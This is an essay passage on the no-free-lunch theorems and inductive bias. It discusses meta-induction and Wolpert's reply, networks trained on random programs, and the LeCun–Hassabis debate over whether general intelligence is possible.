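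For example, suppose twelve people each have a complete list of which of the eight kinds of oatmeal they find tasty. The first nine people all have function A, "tasty if hot or bright". There are about 16.8 million possible combinations of lists for the other three. The tenth person has function A in 65,536 of these combinations, and function D, "tasty if hot or bright but not both", in another 65,536.

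Putting a probability distribution over the possible sources does not avoid the problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) follows earlier work by Baxter in describing meta-learning as learning a prior. To learn a prior by Bayes's rule, a learner must start with a prior over priors, called a hyperprior, which it cannot get from the problems it then learns from. The paper's ideal learner uses a hyperprior over universal computers, which makes the learner as incomputable as Solomonoff induction.

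### A population that never adapts

Evolution might seem to be a counterexample, because our microbial ancestors presumably knew very little, yet their descendants learn well. Ebtekar and colleagues test this with a simplified model of natural selection that uses the modulo-19 problem.

In an infinite population, each creature's genes determine a function that maps every number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. Each day, the creatures receive one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that input unchanged. The first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11. There are no mutations, because the infinite population already contains every function.

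Suppose the population starts with all functions equally common. Only one creature in 6,859 survives the first three days, and all the survivors give the right answers for inputs 4, 8 and 11. If the fourth input is 0, only one survivor in 19 gets it right, the same share as on the first day, so selection has not improved the answers to new inputs. Mathematically, this process is Bayes's rule with a uniform prior, where the starting population is the prior and the survivors are the posterior.

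If instead 1% of the starting population computes the function *x* and the rest is uniform, nearly 99% of the survivors compute *x* after three days, and about 99% of those survivors also survive the fourth. Even if that extra share is only one in a million, *x* makes up about 98% of the survivors after six days with different inputs. So the initial bias can be tiny, but selection cannot create it.

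Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry supplied the bias. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions computed by simple circuits would have been more common than others from the start. This plausibly explains how a useful bias could arise without a designer.

### Following the best record

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts that no method can guarantee good predictions. He proposes meta-induction instead, which bases its predictions on those of other predictors with the best records. It competes only with accessible predictors, those whose predictions are available to it before it makes its own.

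The simplest version copies whichever predictor has done best so far. Schurz points out that this is not always optimal. Suppose that each day only one of two forecasters, A and B, is right, and it is always the one the copier did not choose. On the first day the copier breaks the tie by choosing A, and B is right. The copier switches to B the next day, and A is right. The forecasters are now tied again and the cycle repeats, so the copier is always wrong even though each forecaster is right half the time.

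Schurz's preferred version avoids this problem by taking a weighted average of the predictors' predictions. Each predictor's weight depends on how much better it has done than the meta-inductive method itself. This requires predictions that can take values between 0 and 1, with a loss equal to the distance between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a tasty day and 0 for a bad one.

Researchers in online learning, the branch of computer science that studies such methods, have proved guarantees for several weighting rules. With weights that shrink exponentially as a predictor's losses grow, at a rate suited to the number of rounds, the method's average loss over *T* rounds exceeds that of the best of *K* predictors by at most

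√(ln *K* / 2*T*).

With ten predictors, the limit is 0.34 after 10 rounds, 0.034 after 1,000 and 0.0034 after 100,000. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, whether or not the future resembles the past. The mixture bound for Solomonoff induction is a similar result for log loss.

The table applies this guarantee to 1,000 days of oatmeal. The meta-inductive method has access to the other three methods, and their losses exclude the first day.

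| Method | Same taste every day | Alternating tastes | Coin tosses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict yesterday's taste | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Predict the opposite | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always predict 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Meta-induction | at most 0.024 | at most 0.024 | 0.5 |

All four methods have an average loss of exactly 0.5 over all 2^1,000 possible histories, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. The meta-inductive method does well on regular histories but slightly worse than 0.5 on many irregular ones, which brings its average back to 0.5. Its loss can never exceed about 0.524, because "always predict 1/2" is one of the methods it follows.

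Schurz argues that this combination makes meta-induction worth using, because it succeeds where success is possible and limits the damage elsewhere. Schurz (2016) used probability theory and computer simulations to show that the guarantee and the theorem do not conflict. The uniform distribution gives probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run, although that set is uncountable. Schurz sees no reason to dismiss these sequences in advance, since they are the only ones on which intelligent prediction can succeed.

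### Wolpert's reply

In a reply first circulated in 2021, Wolpert argued that the guarantee is real but does not conflict with his theorems. The theorems compare each learner's expected performance separately, whereas meta-induction uses its rivals' predictions, so its errors are correlated with theirs. Wolpert calls this a free lunch and says several others were already known. One is Parrondo's paradox, in which a player can win by alternating between two losing games in the right way.

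He also doubts that the guarantee is very relevant to science. Scientists do not change theories after every observation, and they consider only a few at a time, so a method that reweights its predictors every round is a poor model of how they work.

Wolpert's older argument about opposed methods still applies. For every prior on which a method that relies on good records does well, there is another on which a method that relies on bad records does equally well. Schurz agrees, but replies that this assumes the first method has no access to the second. If it has access, it will start to follow the second method wherever that method does better. This reply works against any particular opponent, but once the second method is in the pool, someone can define a third that relies on the worst records in the enlarged pool, and the guarantee does not cover it.

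Part of the exchange was a misunderstanding. Wolpert accused Schurz of favouring a uniform prior over frequencies, under which every long-run share of tasty days is equally likely, and objected that statistical physics contradicts this prior. Schurz answered that he had never advocated it and that meta-induction works with any prior.

The guarantee is a strong reason to keep track of which methods have worked, but it does not justify confidence in the next prediction. If bread has nourished people for 1,000 days and poisons them on the next, that one bad prediction adds at most about 0.001 to the average loss. A method with a perfect record could therefore fail completely tomorrow without violating the bound.

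### Training on random programs

If no series of real problems can justify a bias, one could try to train a learner on every kind of problem at once. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated training data by running random programs in a programming language with seven instructions. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Neural networks then learned to predict each symbol from the ones before it.

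In theory, a network with enough capacity, data and training would approach a version of Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time. The researchers call the assumptions about capacity and training unrealistic, and they tested how close ordinary networks would come. Larger networks predicted the programs' outputs better, and outputs of longer programs were harder to predict.

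The networks also transferred some of what they had learned to other tasks. Transformers trained only on random programs became slightly more accurate on 15 tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, transferred best to sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones.

The data alone cannot explain these results. Training used about 64 million of the roughly 10^315 possible sequences of 256 symbols. A lookup table built from the same data could not predict anything about a sequence it had not seen. A network's predictions on unseen sequences must also depend on its own bias, which differs between architectures. Transformers and LSTMs trained on the same outputs did not transfer equally well to the same tasks. In another experiment, both types trained on sequences of 256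 symbols with varying dependence on the past, and only the LSTMs continued to predict well on sequences of 1,024 symbols.

Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that a network's bias matters whenever data are finite, and consider it lucky that networks seem to prefer simple functions. The choice of programming language also introduces bias. They note that the random programs may not give much weight to tasks people care about, whereas books and conversations do because people produced them.

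In a related experiment, a network learned one rule instead of many. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a small transformer to carry out programs step by step, using randomly generated programs that served no purpose. It then correctly ran programs written by people, including binary multiplication, even though these came from a very different distribution. Many other rules fit all the random training programs but give different results on the human-written ones, so the network must have had some bias toward the intended rule.

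### Learning which programs to learn from

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) use one transformer, the generator, to write the programs and a second, the learner, to predict their outputs. Both start with random parameters, and neither trains on natural data.

The difficulty was deciding which programs to reward. If the generator were rewarded for outputs that were hard to predict, it could just add random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead rewarded programs whose outputs would move the learner's parameters in the direction they had been moving during the second half of training so far. Outputs the learner already predicts well barely move the parameters, and random outputs move them in unrelated directions.

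The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, speech, melodies and DNA without further training. Its loss fell predictably as they used more computing power, following a power law

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^−α,

where *C* is the amount of computing and *E*, *A* and α are constants fitted for each kind of data. The learner could also pick up tasks from examples in its input. After enough examples, it reversed strings almost perfectly. When asked to add numbers, it began to get the lower four binary digits right after about four examples and the upper four after eight.

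Progress was much slower when programs in the same language were drawn from a fixed prior that favours short ones. Among 164 million such programs, some produced arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none produced Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic sequences. The generator found a Fibonacci program by round 512, whereas the fixed prior would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. A prior that eventually covers every program may therefore be nearly useless to a learner with limited computing power.

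Cowsik and colleagues explain the transfer by distinguishing universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, such as the vocabulary of English. A model can learn the first kind from random programs but not the second. The results support the idea that very different kinds of real data share some structure with the outputs of programs. The theorem for a series of problems implies that no amount of practice on programs could have guaranteed this.

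The system also started with a bias. The researchers chose the transformer architecture and the programming language, and they selected the reward after trying several. They also tuned settings such as the learning rate by checking performance on text and DNA, although the networks never trained on either. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with larger ones.

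Networks trained on artificial grammars, which give a more specialised prior, beat the self-play models on text and code but did worse on images, music and speech. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) reports that a model trained only on artificial data with statistics like those of text can infer features of natural language from context. People supplied part of that model's bias by choosing which statistics the data should have.

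### Whether general intelligence is possible

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) draws the much broader conclusion that truly general intelligence is infeasible, because the theorems show that no single algorithm is best for every problem. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist, is a co-author. The paper argues that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is the best human chess player, but a program that beats him is not hard to write. On this view, people seem general to themselves because they do not notice the tasks they cannot do.

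The theorems rule out a learner that beats chance on every possible problem, but they do not give specialists an advantage over general learners. A program that only predicts how proteins fold has the same average performance over all problems as one that also handles other tasks. The broader program's extra successes are offset by failures elsewhere, but those failures can be on random functions that nobody will ever want to predict.

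A bias can rule out almost every function and still leave enough to cover a great many subjects. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^1,048,576 possible target functions. Those that a program of at most 1,000 bits can compute, in some fixed language, make up less than one in 2^1,047,000 of the total, but there could be almost 2^1,001 of them. By the finite-class bound, if the target is any one of these, a learner that returns any of them that fits 35,000 random examples will, with 95% confidence, have an error below 10%. Finding such a function could take an impractical amount of computing, but that problem is separate from the no-free-lunch theorems.

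Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from limited resources. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so one that concentrates on a few tasks should do better. This assumes that the tasks share little, since otherwise energy spent learning one task could also help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and can do harm when they compete for the same parts of a network. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

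They also reject Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence, which covers all computable environments, as infeasible. But that definition gives simpler environments more weight, so a theorem about an average that counts all problems equally does not show that a high score on it is impossible.

LeCun had made a similar case on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disagreed. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

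This claim is too strong if taken literally. A Turing machine can run any program, but Putnam's diagonal argument shows that no computable learner can discover every program from data. Goldfeder and colleagues make the more practical reply that people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Hassabis's other argument is stronger. Brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. A bias formed on one set of problems has worked on many others that did not shape it. Rathmanner and Hutter also appeal to experience in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* when they reject the conclusion that general learning is futile. Past successes cannot prove that the next problem will resemble the earlier ones, but they are good evidence that the problems people meet have much in common.

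The breadth of current AI models is evidence of the same kind. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said in 2026 that they were strong at mathematics and programming and that their reasoning kept getting more general. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he would probably have called them artificial general intelligence if he had seen them seven years earlier, though he thought they still could not learn from experience.

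Specialists may still do better on particular tasks, as the networks trained on artificial grammars did on text. Goldfeder and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of what a specialized system can achieve. Such results are a reason to build specialists where accuracy in one field matters most, but they do not show that a broad system must perform poorly.

Goldfeder and colleagues' own goal is very broad. They want systems that can adapt quickly enough to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and that can also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. The word "useful" excludes the random functions that make universal success impossible. Because they leave the word undefined, they too rely on an inexact distinction between the problems that matter and all the others.
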